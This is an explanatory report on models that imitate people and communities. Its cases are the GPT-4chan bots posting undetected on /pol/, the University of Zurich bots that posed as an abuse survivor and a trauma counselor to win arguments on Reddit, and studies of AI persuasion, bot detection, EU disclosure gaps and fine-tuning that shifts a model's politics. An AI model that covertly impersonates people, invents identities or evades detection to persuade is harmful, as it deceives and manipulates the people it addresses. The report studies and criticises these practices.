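Twins built from a person's own writing have done worse. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) had models read people's texts and fill in personality questionnaires for them. Most models' answers stayed near the population average, with GPT-4 as a limited exception. Most people are near the average too, so such a model makes small errors without distinguishing between people. In the economic games, the fine-tuned model achieved a lower error (0.24) than any of the prompted models by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

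### Words the person never said

A model of a person can misrepresent its subject, as a model of a group can, but it can also attribute statements to someone who never made them. In the Dennett experiment, he had never made any of the statements the model produced, and ordinary readers could hardly tell them from his own. Schwitzgebel and colleagues discuss this danger as a kind of counterfeiting. Making the model more accurate doesn't remove the danger, because if nine in ten of its answers match the person's views, readers have more reason to believe the one that doesn't.

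Some of these researchers obtained consent as a safeguard. Dennett gave permission. Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel, who had built earlier pilot models of him, also worked with him and discussed the legal and ethical questions. The interview participants gave informed consent and received $60. The researchers have not released the interviews or the twins, and the terms of consent allow only academic use.

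Anyone can obtain published text without the author's consent. An author's books are on sale, and *InterviewSim* (2026) simulates real individuals from archived public interviews. The paper notes that this field still lacks datasets and test methods. Permission is also hard to define in advance, because a person can agree to the use of certain texts but not to each answer a model will later produce from them.

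Dennett died in April 2024, so he can no longer agree to a model trained on his writing, object to it or correct it. There is a reasonable case for using models of dead authors as a way into a large body of work, especially if each answer comes with the pages that support it. The case is much weaker for asking what Dennett would have thought of something that happened after his death, because no page can support the answer and he can't deny it.

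A model trained on private text may also repeat it. The partisan Twitter models often reproduced tweets from their training data, and *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on an author's books can make a model reproduce long passages it had memorized earlier. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no copied passages in their excerpts, but their sources were published books. An adapter trained on someone's emails could reveal medical news or a quarrel, including things other people wrote to them in confidence. Giving each person a separate adapter at least makes it possible to delete one person's data without retraining a shared model.

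### The law on digital replicas

The United States has no federal right over digital replicas of a person, and state laws vary, especially about the dead. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would create a federal right covering a person's voice and visual likeness, which could last up to 70 years after death, according to Particle.news' *Senate Judiciary Panel Clears No Fakes Act* (2026). The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026 (S&P Global, 2026), but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on September 30 (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026), and it has not become law. According to the law firm CMS, versions from 2023, 2024 and 2025 also failed, and the British government is considering a similar right. Even if the bill passes, it would not cover a model that only writes like someone,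 because a prose style is neither a voice as the bill defines it nor a visual likeness. Copyright doesn't protect style either, but Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that copying an author's books to train an imitator should not count as fair use, the exception that permits some copying without permission.

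## A model trained on 4chan posts and released among its users

On June 3, 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, announced in a video that he had trained a model on posts from "Politically Incorrect", or /pol/, a board on the anonymous message site 4chan, and let it post there as if it were a person. He called it GPT-4chan. Nobody had asked the board's users for permission, whereas Daniel Dennett had agreed to a model of his writing. According to The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI, many /pol/ users frequently express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views.

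### One post every 52 seconds

Kilcher started with GPT-J, a freely available model with 6 billion weights. He fine-tuned it on a published collection of 134.5 million posts from 2016 to 2019, about 28 times the number of tweets Jiang and colleagues used for each party. 4chan has no upvotes, so the corpus doesn't favor popular opinions the way OpinionGPT's does. It still favors people who post a lot, and because the posts are anonymous, nobody can tell how many people wrote them.

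Kilcher said the model "perfectly encapsulated the mix of offensiveness, nihilism, trolling" and distrust on the board, though this was his impression rather than a measurement of how closely the model imitated the board.

Kilcher began with one bot and then set up nine more, according to Mellor's *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (2022). The nine posted about 15,000 times in 24 hours, or once every 52 seconds each. Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) reports that these made up more than 10% of the board's posts that day. Vee's *Automated Trolling* (2022) adds that after users identified the bots, Kilcher adjusted them and sent them back. In all, the bots posted about 30,000 times.

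The number of posts made users suspicious. Kilcher later said they had wondered why someone from the Seychelles was posting in every thread. They started threads to find out who it was, and some suspected a government agent or a team. Others suggested a bot, but some disagreed because the replies didn't read like a bot's.

Blank posts eventually revealed the bots. People on /pol/ often post a picture without any text, and the model had learned to imitate these posts. The bots couldn't attach pictures, so theirs were empty. The model was reproducing its training data accurately, but that data didn't include the pictures people had posted.

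A more careful operator could easily have posted less often and deleted the blank posts, so the users' success doesn't show that people can recognize such a model by its writing. Mellor reports that users were still accusing each other of being bots after Kilcher had removed his.

### Was it more truthful than GPT-3?

In the video, Kilcher said that fine-tuning on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model". He based this on *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Lin and colleagues wrote these questions because next-word training also rewards a model for predicting people's mistakes. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model predicted seven years of bad luck. The smallest answered only "You smash a mirror", which they counted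 as true but uninformative.

In the main version of the test, models write their own answers. An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would get a perfect score for truthfulness. Lin and colleagues therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative.

| Who answered | True | Both true and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion weights | 20.4% | 18.2% |
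| GPT-3, 350 million weights | 37.0% | 14.2% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 26.8% | 18.2% |
| UnifiedQA, 60 million weights | 58.0% | 8.0% |
| A person with internet access | 94% | 87% |

The tiny UnifiedQA model did best among these models on truth and worst on truth and information combined. Even before Kilcher trained it on 4chan posts, GPT-J was ahead of the large GPT-3 model.

The test also has a multiple-choice version, which checks whether a model gives true answers a higher probability than false ones. The false answers are often popular misconceptions, so a model that has learned them can do worse than chance. None of the models Lin and colleagues tested did significantly better than guessing. One of the test's creators later pointed out that GPT-4chan scored 22.5% on the form with one correct answer per question, where random guessing scores 22.6%.

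A model that starts below chance can score higher after losing some of what it learned. Suppose it gets 18% of the questions right because it often picks popular errors, and further training turns half of its answers into random guesses. Its score rises to 20.3% without it learning anything true. The Gradient makes the same argument and suggests that fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings would have raised its score even more. GPT-4chan also did better than GPT-J on written answers, but irrelevant replies could explain that.

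The scores therefore don't support Kilcher's claim. They are better evidence that the test is flawed, and he told Vice that his results had "exposed weaknesses in current benchmarks". Vee considers this a legitimate contribution to research. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) replaced the multiple-choice version because of another weakness. The researcher Alex Turner had shown that one could often pick the right answer from the options without reading the question.

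### Training the model

Few critics objected to the training itself. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, University of Vermont graduate student Kathryn Cramer (posting as KCramer) said she could understand training a model on 4chan and testing its truthfulness. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, agreed there was nothing wrong with this.

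On June 21, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University published a letter condemning Kilcher's deployment of the model, and 360 people had signed it by July 5. Liang and Reich accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to detect it. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank* wrongly reported that they were condemning the model's creation.

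Kilcher had suggested this use himself. Writing as ykilcher, in *GPT-4chan*, the model's page on Hugging Face, he proposed comparing the probabilities that the model gives to a text x before and after fine-tuning:

log p_4chan(x) − log p_GPT-J(x)

A high value means the training made the text more probable, so the text resembles posts on /pol/. Kilcher described early results on toxic text as promising. The measure would presumably also flag harmless slang from the board, since it detects only resemblance.

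### Posting without consent

The objections to running the bots were stronger. Oakden-Rayner wrote that Kilcher had performed "human experiments without informing users, without consent or oversight" on a forum with many teenagers. Kilcher told Vice that he was a YouTuber, not an academic, and called the project "a prank and light-hearted trolling". He argued that a bot writing in the board's usual style hardly changed the board, and that his bots were milder than most users. He also said he had limited how long they ran, and he asked critics for one actual instance of harm.

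The critics' replies were mostly about likely harm rather than observed harm. Roman Ring, an engineer at DeepMind, thought the bots had reinforced the board's opinions and might have pushed someone over the edge. Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, said that people shouldn't have to wait for damage they can foresee.

The lack of a known victim is weak evidence that the bots were harmless. If they made many readers slightly more hostile, no one could identify a particular victim. Finding such an effect would require comparing people who saw the posts with similar people who didn't. But the critics' evidence was weak too. Cramer tried the model four times, got three bad responses and estimated that perhaps 20,000 of the 30,000 posts were toxic. Four attempts are too few to support that estimate, although Kilcher warned on his own page that offensive output was very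 likely.

He was a YouTuber, which explains why no ethics board reviewed the project, but the objection about consent still applies because the users didn't know about the bots. Andrey Kurenkov, who later signed the letter, also reports in The Gradient that the YouTuber had originally planned a paper treating the bots as a kind of Turing test.

Not everyone who disapproved of the bots supported the letter. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quotes Dustin Tran of Google Brain, who opposed unrestricted deployment but saw "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" in a letter against one independent researcher. Vee doubts that there is an "AI community" that can set rules for everyone who downloads free tools. She also asks whether the people who collected the posts and those who provided the tools share some responsibility. These are good reasons not to focus only on Kilcher,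 but they don't justify his decision to deceive the board's users.

### Publishing the weights

Kilcher put the trained model on Hugging Face, saying he wanted others to be able to reproduce his results. Oakden-Rayner thought the site should restrict access, as medical researchers do with sensitive data. Applicants would have to describe their research and sign an agreement.

Kilcher asked what harm people could do with GPT-4chan that they couldn't do with GPT-J or a list of swear words. He had kept the bots' code private, and he said it was hard to make the model write anything targeted. He was right that others could have repeated the training, because the base model and the posts were public. But the project had taken him about three months, and anyone who downloaded the model could skip much of that work.

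Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called the experiment on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate". The company still kept the model available at first because it thought researchers could learn from it, but it added warnings and removed the box that let visitors try the model on the page. It then restricted access and soon stopped all downloads.

In *Conditions for availability*, Kilcher, writing as ykilcher, offered to accept any conditions Hugging Face wanted. An employee replied that the company had blocked the model indefinitely because no license or access system could ensure that people used it only for research. The employee also confirmed that Kilcher had contacted the company a few weeks before the release, and said the company should have asked him to wait.

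By then, people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and copies were available through the Internet Archive. The block made the model less convenient to get but couldn't remove those copies. Restrictions on later models have varied. frzr-labs' *Yotsuba*, a remake based on a newer model, is available only to researchers whose identity the developers can verify. In 2025 the same site listed the files of v2ray's *GPT4chan-8B*, another model trained on 4chan, under a license that allows almost any use.

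### Can a program spot the imitation?

The effects of releasing such a model depend heavily on whether anyone can recognize its posts. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, tested whether a program could tell imitations from real replies. They took 20 replies from each of 250 users of X, 492 users of Reddit's politics forum and 59 groups of similar accounts on Bluesky. Nine open models then imitated these users in one-sentence replies to the same messages.

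The researchers trained a version of BERT to tell human replies from machine replies, using equal numbers of each, and tested it on replies it had not seen. When the models writing the replies were prompted with only a description of the user, the BERT classifier was always at least 85% accurate, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Adding ten of the user's own replies to the prompt lowered the detector's accuracy by about 2 to 6 points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning made some assistant models harder to detect but several base models easier to detect. The researchers also had each model write 20 replies and kept the one that a separate program was most likely to classify as human, which usually lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points. Pagan and colleagues put the overall accuracy after these improvements at 70% to 80%. Emotional tone, including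 toxicity, remained one of the clearest differences between the models' replies and human ones.

The less detectable replies were also less similar in meaning to what the person had written. For Reddit, the median similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20 with the best combination of prompting and fine-tuning, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. This drop is a problem for simulating someone's opinions but matters little for running bots.

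These results seem to conflict with the experiment on 30 authors, in which a detection program flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned excerpts. This is probably because Chakrabarty and colleagues used a ready-made detector, while Pagan and colleagues trained theirs on replies by the models they were testing. A moderator facing an unknown bot has no such replies to train a detector on, so 70% to 80% may be too optimistic.

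Readers may miss differences between human and model writing that a program can find. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants saw two conversations of the same length and structure under a Reddit post and picked the one they thought was human. Pagan and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that models can fool casual observers.

Even 75% accuracy isn't enough to justify removing individual posts. Suppose one post in ten comes from a bot, roughly as on /pol/ that day, and a program correctly classifies 75% of posts by bots and 75% of posts by people. Out of 1,000 posts, it would flag 75 of the 100 by bots and 225 of the 900 by people, so three-quarters of the flagged posts would be by people.

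Checking many posts by the same account works better. If the program's mistakes were independent, a majority verdict on 21 posts would be right more than 99% of the time. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the program is likely to repeatedly misjudge someone with an unusual style. This helps little on an anonymous board, but it could work on Reddit, where researchers from the University of Zurich later covertly ran bots under ordinary account names.

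## The covert persuasion experiment on Reddit's Change My View

Change My View is a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, where people post an opinion for others to argue against. Anyone who replies directly to a post has to challenge some part of it. If a reply makes the poster reconsider, the poster awards it a delta (∆). From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tried to earn deltas with replies that language models wrote. They posted these from ordinary-looking accounts without telling the users, the moderators or Reddit.

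The researchers are anonymous and never published a full paper. The extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* reports their results. One part of the experiment used a model trained on the forum's comments, making it a rare field test of whether a model trained to write in a particular voice is more persuasive than one prompted to do so.

### Three ways to write a reply

A program first dropped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. It then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three arms:

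- **Generic:** the models saw only the post's title and text.
- **Personalized:** the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community aligned:** a version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on comments that had earned a delta before the experiment, wrote the replies.

The remaining steps were the same for all three. The system wrote 16 drafts, a language model compared them in a knockout tournament, and one of the accounts posted the winner, typically about 15 minutes later. A researcher also checked the comments for harmful content.

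The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded posts that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478. The last column of the table compares each arm with people who had written at least 30 comments on the forum in the year before the experiment.

| Who wrote the replies | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Regular users with a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
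| Personalized models | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4% |
| Generic models | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7% |
| Model fine-tuned on successful comments | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9% |
| People | 2.7% | 2–3% | |

The fine-tuned model did about three times as well as people but only about half as well as the prompted models. These percentages are based on few deltas. If the 478 posts were split about evenly, the personalized arm earned about 29, the generic arm 27 and the fine-tuned arm 14. Given the margin of error, the 7.8-point gap between the generic and fine-tuned arms could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 15 points, so it is probably real but could be small. The personalized and generic arms differed by only about two deltas, so profiling the users, which later caused much of the anger, had no detectable benefit.

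### Does sounding like the community help?

The experiment provides no evidence that imitating a community makes a model more persuasive, and some evidence that it makes it less so. But the fine-tuned arm used only GPT-4o, while the other two arms also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The tournaments in those arms therefore compared more varied drafts, and Claude or Llama may have argued better than GPT-4o. A fair test would have compared GPT-4o with and without the fine-tuning.

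There is also reason to expect little from this kind of training, because a model trained only on successful comments can't learn what set them apart from the failures. Suppose that 40% of successful comments and 39% of unsuccessful ones open with a personal story. The model will learn to open with a story 40% of the time, although stories hardly help. It learns to write like people who earned deltas, who mostly write like everyone else on the forum.

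Fine-tuning might still help a bot to blend in. The researchers didn't report suspicion separately for each arm, so the experiment can't settle that.

### What a delta measures

The poster alone decides whether to award a delta, and the standard is loose. In an example discussion from the abstract, a poster gives one in thanks for a reply that raised "factors that I previously ignored". Nobody measured the posters' opinions before and after the discussion, or asked them again a month later. The results also exclude the many people who read a discussion without taking part.

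The human baseline is also easy to beat, because it includes every direct reply, however careless. A fairer comparison is with regular users who had already earned at least 30 deltas. The generic models still did better than 96.5% of them, and the fine-tuned model did better than 75.4%.

More than half of the posts are missing from the analysis. If people tend to delete posts when no reply has changed their minds, leaving those posts out inflates the success rates. In the worst case, where none of the discarded posts would have produced a delta, the three arms combined would have about 70 deltas from 1,061 posts, or 6.6%. That is still more than twice the human rate, though the human rate might also fall if it included deleted posts.

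The researchers wrote that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, and they took this as a hint that networks of such bots could work. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the researchers told the forum's users they had started with 34 accounts, and that 21 had been shadow-banned within two weeks. A shadow ban hides an account's posts from everyone else, so users had no chance to become suspicious of the hidden comments. It is unclear whether the bans had anything to do with the writing, since new accounts that behave oddly can also be shadow-banned.

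### Invented people

Some of the accounts adopted personas. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and described the woman who had abused him at 15. Another wrote as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter, and another posed as a trauma counselor. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* describes one that posed as a former surrogate mother and argued against a ban on paid surrogacy.

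In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label the 1,532 bot comments that the moderators released. It found a first-person claim to some identity in 42.9% of them, though this broad category includes ordinary remarks about the writer's job. About 65% of the comments appealed to personal experience, but only 4% to formal credentials. In earlier studies of the forum, most human comments made no claim to authority. Jaidka and Ahmed haven't yet compared the bots with people in the same discussions, which would be a better test.

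These identities are separate from the trained voice, because any assistant model can claim to be a trauma counselor if its prompt allows it, and two of the three arms involved no fine-tuning. The Decoder suggests that the identities were part of the personalized arm, but the released comments don't show which arm produced them, so nobody outside the team can tell whether a false identity made a delta more likely.

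Training can produce false identities even when nobody asks for them. Some people presumably earned their deltas with a true statement such as "I'm a nurse". A model that imitates them will make the same claim falsely, much as GPT-4chan copied picture posts without the pictures.

The researchers can't blame this on automation alone, because they said they had read every comment. Either they didn't count a false history of abuse as harmful or they missed it. They also let through a comment that, according to The Decoder, argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed.

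### What the researchers owed the forum

The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after collecting their data, and the moderators told the forum on April 26. The moderators objected that the forum bans undisclosed AI comments, that the bots had deceived people about who they were, and that the team had profiled users without permission. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone. They asked the university to prevent publication, arguing that it would encourage similar covert experiments.

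The objection was to this team's methods, not to research in general. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, one moderator pointed to a list of earlier studies the forum had helped with and said this team, unlike those researchers, had manipulated members instead of observing them. Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if people no longer trusted that they were talking to a person.

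The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule but maintained that the subject was important enough to justify doing so. They argued that "an unaware setting was necessary" because paid participants in a laboratory know they are being studied, unlike the targets of a real campaign. They called their 10 to 15 comments a day negligible compared with the forum's 7,000.

That argument explains why the researchers couldn't warn each poster in advance. It doesn't explain why they couldn't ask the moderators, except that the moderators would have refused, as they later confirmed. Nor does it justify having the AI pose as an abuse survivor, since the researchers could have tested its arguments without giving it a biography. Their defense is weakened further by what they wrote in the profiling model's prompt. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers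 Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, they told the model that the users had "provided informed consent" and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy.

The researchers said that the university's ethics committee had approved their approach and accepted that prior consent was impractical. The university, however, told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and fully comply with the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding, and the researchers admit they ignored the part about the rules.

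At first, the university gave the project's leader a formal warning but described the risks as minimal and declined to block publication. After the outcry, it promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before such experiments. The researchers then decided not to publish. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and it later told Research Live that it had improved its detection tools. Swissinfo reported that Zurich's data protection commissioner was also concerned about the profiling.

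### AI against expert persuaders

Deltas are a crude measure, but better-controlled experiments also find that AI can be very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had British participants discuss a policy with either a person or an AI, without telling them which. They measured agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and compared the change with that of people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

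AI moved people by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary participants who acted as persuaders, 6.9 for professional canvassers, and 8.3 for elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and prepared for about eight hours. In a separate test, participants could give part of a real £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

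The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly couldn't tell when a claim was false.

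This suggests another explanation for the fine-tuned model's weak result on Change My View. If AI persuades by making more claims than a person would, training it to write as people do could remove part of its advantage. Counting the claims in each arm's comments would test this, but the release isn't sorted by arm.

These AI persuaders were ordinary commercial models instructed to provide information. None imitated a community or was fine-tuned on one. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

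### Eight quiet weeks and one open conversation

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot they had built for everyday use. For eight weeks, some voters used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary version and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

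When answers are counted as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, the eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 1 percentage point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was just about statistically significant and roughly a tenth the size of the open one.

The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. The rarity of mentions can't fully explain the small effect, though. Among people who did receive an argument because of the hidden instructions, the estimated effect was still only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. The mentions had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212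 in the open conversation. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

Timing explains part of the gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately and the covert effect after days or weeks. Among people who had raised a suitable subject within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was about three times as large as in the whole group, but still less than a third of the open conversation's effect. Velez and colleagues caution that this comparison isn't a clean experiment, since people chose their own subjects.

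Velez's experiment and the one on Reddit hid different things from participants, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Velez's participants knew that they were talking to a machine but not that it was trying to persuade them. On Change My View, where hidden bots did very well, everyone knew that the replies were meant to persuade, because that is the forum's purpose, but not that a machine had written some of them. The posters had asked for an argument and were ready to read it. In that respect their situation was closer to the open conversation, which makes the bots' high success rates less surprising.

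A bot on an ordinary forum would have to hide both, and its readers wouldn't have asked to be persuaded. Neither experiment measures how well such a bot would work. The experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that much of the difficulty would be getting people's attention. It also weakens the Zurich team's claim that research on covert persuasion can't be done with consent. Its participants had agreed to take part in a study and knew they might encounter persuasive information, but they weren't told which subject the chatbot would push. This is less realistic than telling people nothing, but it didn't harm a forum.

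### What real campaigns are known to do

Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI for two-way text conversations with voters and others. Jaidka and Ahmed cite a 2024 report that OpenAI had stopped five attempts to use its models for deceptive activity. Some such operations generated comments and fake personas, and some attracted little audience.

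Neither paper identifies a campaign that fine-tuned a model on the community it was targeting. One may well exist, since a covert operator wouldn't announce it and readers can't tell from a finished comment how it was made. But on the Zurich evidence, an operator has little reason to fine-tune a model just to be more convincing, because prompting takes less work and was more persuasive.

There are other reasons to train a model. An operator who fine-tunes an open model doesn't depend on a company that can refuse requests or close accounts. Training may also help a bot sound like a member of the community, as it did for the LLaMA-2 model that seemed more credible than real Reddit users. Influence campaigns may therefore use a trained persona mainly to get accepted into a conversation, and a stronger general model to supply the arguments.

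### Which bots must now identify themselves

In the European Union, the main disclosure duties are in force. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that lawmakers postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems but left its transparency rules alone, and these have applied since August 2, 2026. The legal text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, sets out three duties that matter for bots like these:

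- Companies and others that provide an AI system for direct interaction with people must design it so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers must put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text. Systems already on the market in August had until December 2, 2026, so this duty now covers them too.
- Organizations and professionals who use AI to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, must say so. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

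Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. The rules also cover providers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output.

A campaign that copied the Zurich setup could look for gaps in the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI applies only if the AI communicates with them directly rather than through a human intermediary. An operator whose staff approve and post each comment might claim to be such an intermediary, and might also claim that the staff's approval is the human review that exempts a text from labeling. The second claim looks weak because the Commission requires a substantive review by someone with relevant knowledge, the law requires a person or organization to take responsibility for the publication, and an anonymous account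 shows no sign of either. But the authorities would first have to find the operator, and the Act does not cover private individuals who use AI for non-professional purposes.

The machine-readable marks don't depend on the operator's honesty in the same way, but readers can't see them, so they help only if the platform checks for them.

Private rules go further on paper, but they did not stop the Zurich team. Besides the forum's own ban, Reddit forbids misleading impersonation, and Jaidka and Ahmed note that OpenAI's policies require disclosure when people interact with an automated system.

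Disclosure may also be less effective than its supporters hope. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A label would probably not make a good argument about teachers' pay less convincing. It would be more effective against the invented identities, because a reader who knows that a machine wrote the comment has no reason to believe that its author survived abuse.

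## Narrow training data that shifts a model's politics on other subjects

A company that fine-tunes a model for a narrow job, such as answering questions about taxes, may change the model's politics without meaning to. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Robert Graham, Edward Stevinson and Yariv Barsheshat fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 answers about economics. The model's answers about crime, the environment and culture moved in the same political direction as the economics answers.

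### Two hundred answers about economics

The researchers wrote 200 technical questions, and Anthropic's Claude answered each one as a right-leaning economist, as a left-leaning economist and as a balanced textbook. Asked about the best tax base, Claude recommended taxing consumption over capital in the right-leaning answer and progressive taxes on income and wealth in the left-leaning one. In the balanced answer, it weighed efficiency against fairness and administrative cost. All three kinds of answer use dry academic prose and avoid parties, politicians and social controversies. Training on partisan tweets made models more hostile toward the other side, but these answers contain no hostility for a model to copy.

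Graham and his colleagues trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set and measured what they call breadth, meaning how many subjects outside the training data shift. A second copy of GPT-4.1 rated each answer from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning). For each subject, the shift is

average score after fine-tuning − average score before

and the subject counts if its shift is larger than chance would explain.

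The original model scored 0.65 on criminal justice. Training on right-leaning economics answers lowered this by 0.32, and training on left-leaning ones raised it by 0.20. The shifts were −0.25 and +0.17 on the environment, and −0.13 and +0.20 on cultural taste. Scores on all ten political and cultural subjects moved in the expected direction for both trained models, by about 0.2 on average. Scores on everyday subjects such as food and shopping mostly moved too, but those on hobbies such as jigsaw puzzles barely did.

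Using GPT-4.1 to rate versions of itself is a weakness, so Graham and colleagues repeated the ratings with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose ratings largely agreed. They also had the original and trained versions choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to 159 questions, which requires no rating. The original model chose the left-leaning answer 70% of the time, the right-trained model 42% and the left-trained model 86%.

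The shifts were much smaller in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, at −0.04 and +0.09. Training on the balanced answers moved Gemma by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning answers did, so the slant of the data can't explain all of Gemma's movement.

Training on the balanced answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right on all ten subjects, by 0.05 on average and by 0.11 on criminal justice. Graham and his colleagues conclude that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications for this model. But the original model wasn't balanced. It averaged 0.58, so the shift to the right brought it closer to the middle of the scale.

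### How much of the shift needs training?

The second measure, amplification, is the shift caused by fine-tuning minus the shift caused by prompting. To measure the effect of prompting, the researchers put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt and told the model to keep the same perspective and values on all topics.

On new economics questions, prompting produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On other subjects, fine-tuning moved the model by an average of 0.20 with either left-leaning or right-leaning examples. Prompting moved it by an average of 0.15 with the left-leaning examples, but only about 0.01 with the right-leaning ones. On criminal justice, prompting with right-leaning economics examples moved the answers 0.11 to the left, while fine-tuning moved them 0.31 to the right, a difference of 0.42.

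Graham and colleagues suggest prompting as an easy way to preview which way fine-tuning will shift a model. This would have worked for the left-leaning data, but for the right-leaning data it would have given the wrong prediction on crime.

The comparison also favors fine-tuning, because the prompted model saw five examples and the fine-tuned model saw 200. At about 150 words each, all 200 answers would have fit in a single GPT-4.1 prompt. Without a test of that longer prompt, we can't tell how much of the amplification comes from training and how much from having more examples.

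### Extreme answers

To test whether the models had also become more extreme, the researchers wrote 85 prompts meant to draw out hard-right views, such as claims about race and intelligence, and 85 meant to draw out hard-left views, such as support for political violence. The table shows average extremity scores, from 0 (no extreme content) to 1 (fully extreme).

| Training data | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
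|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Right-coded musical taste | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Left-coded musical taste | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Workplace advice | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Training on right-leaning economics answers raised the score on hard-right prompts no more than training on balanced ones did, and it also raised the score on hard-left prompts. But when the team repeated the hard-right prompts with more answers to each, the scores were 0.14 for the original model, 0.29 after balanced economics and 0.40 after right-leaning economics. So the slant does matter, but balanced data also produced more than half of the increase.

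The scoring may explain part of the shift. A model scores as less extreme when it pushes back against an extreme premise, and a refusal without an explanation scores around 0.5. A model that has learned to give terse, textbook-style answers could therefore score as more extreme because it lectures less.

Some answers were extreme, though. One from the right-leaning economics model was that the remaining gaps between Black and white Americans come mainly from skills and preferences rather than discrimination. One from the left-leaning model was that real redistribution usually requires violence or a credible threat of it.

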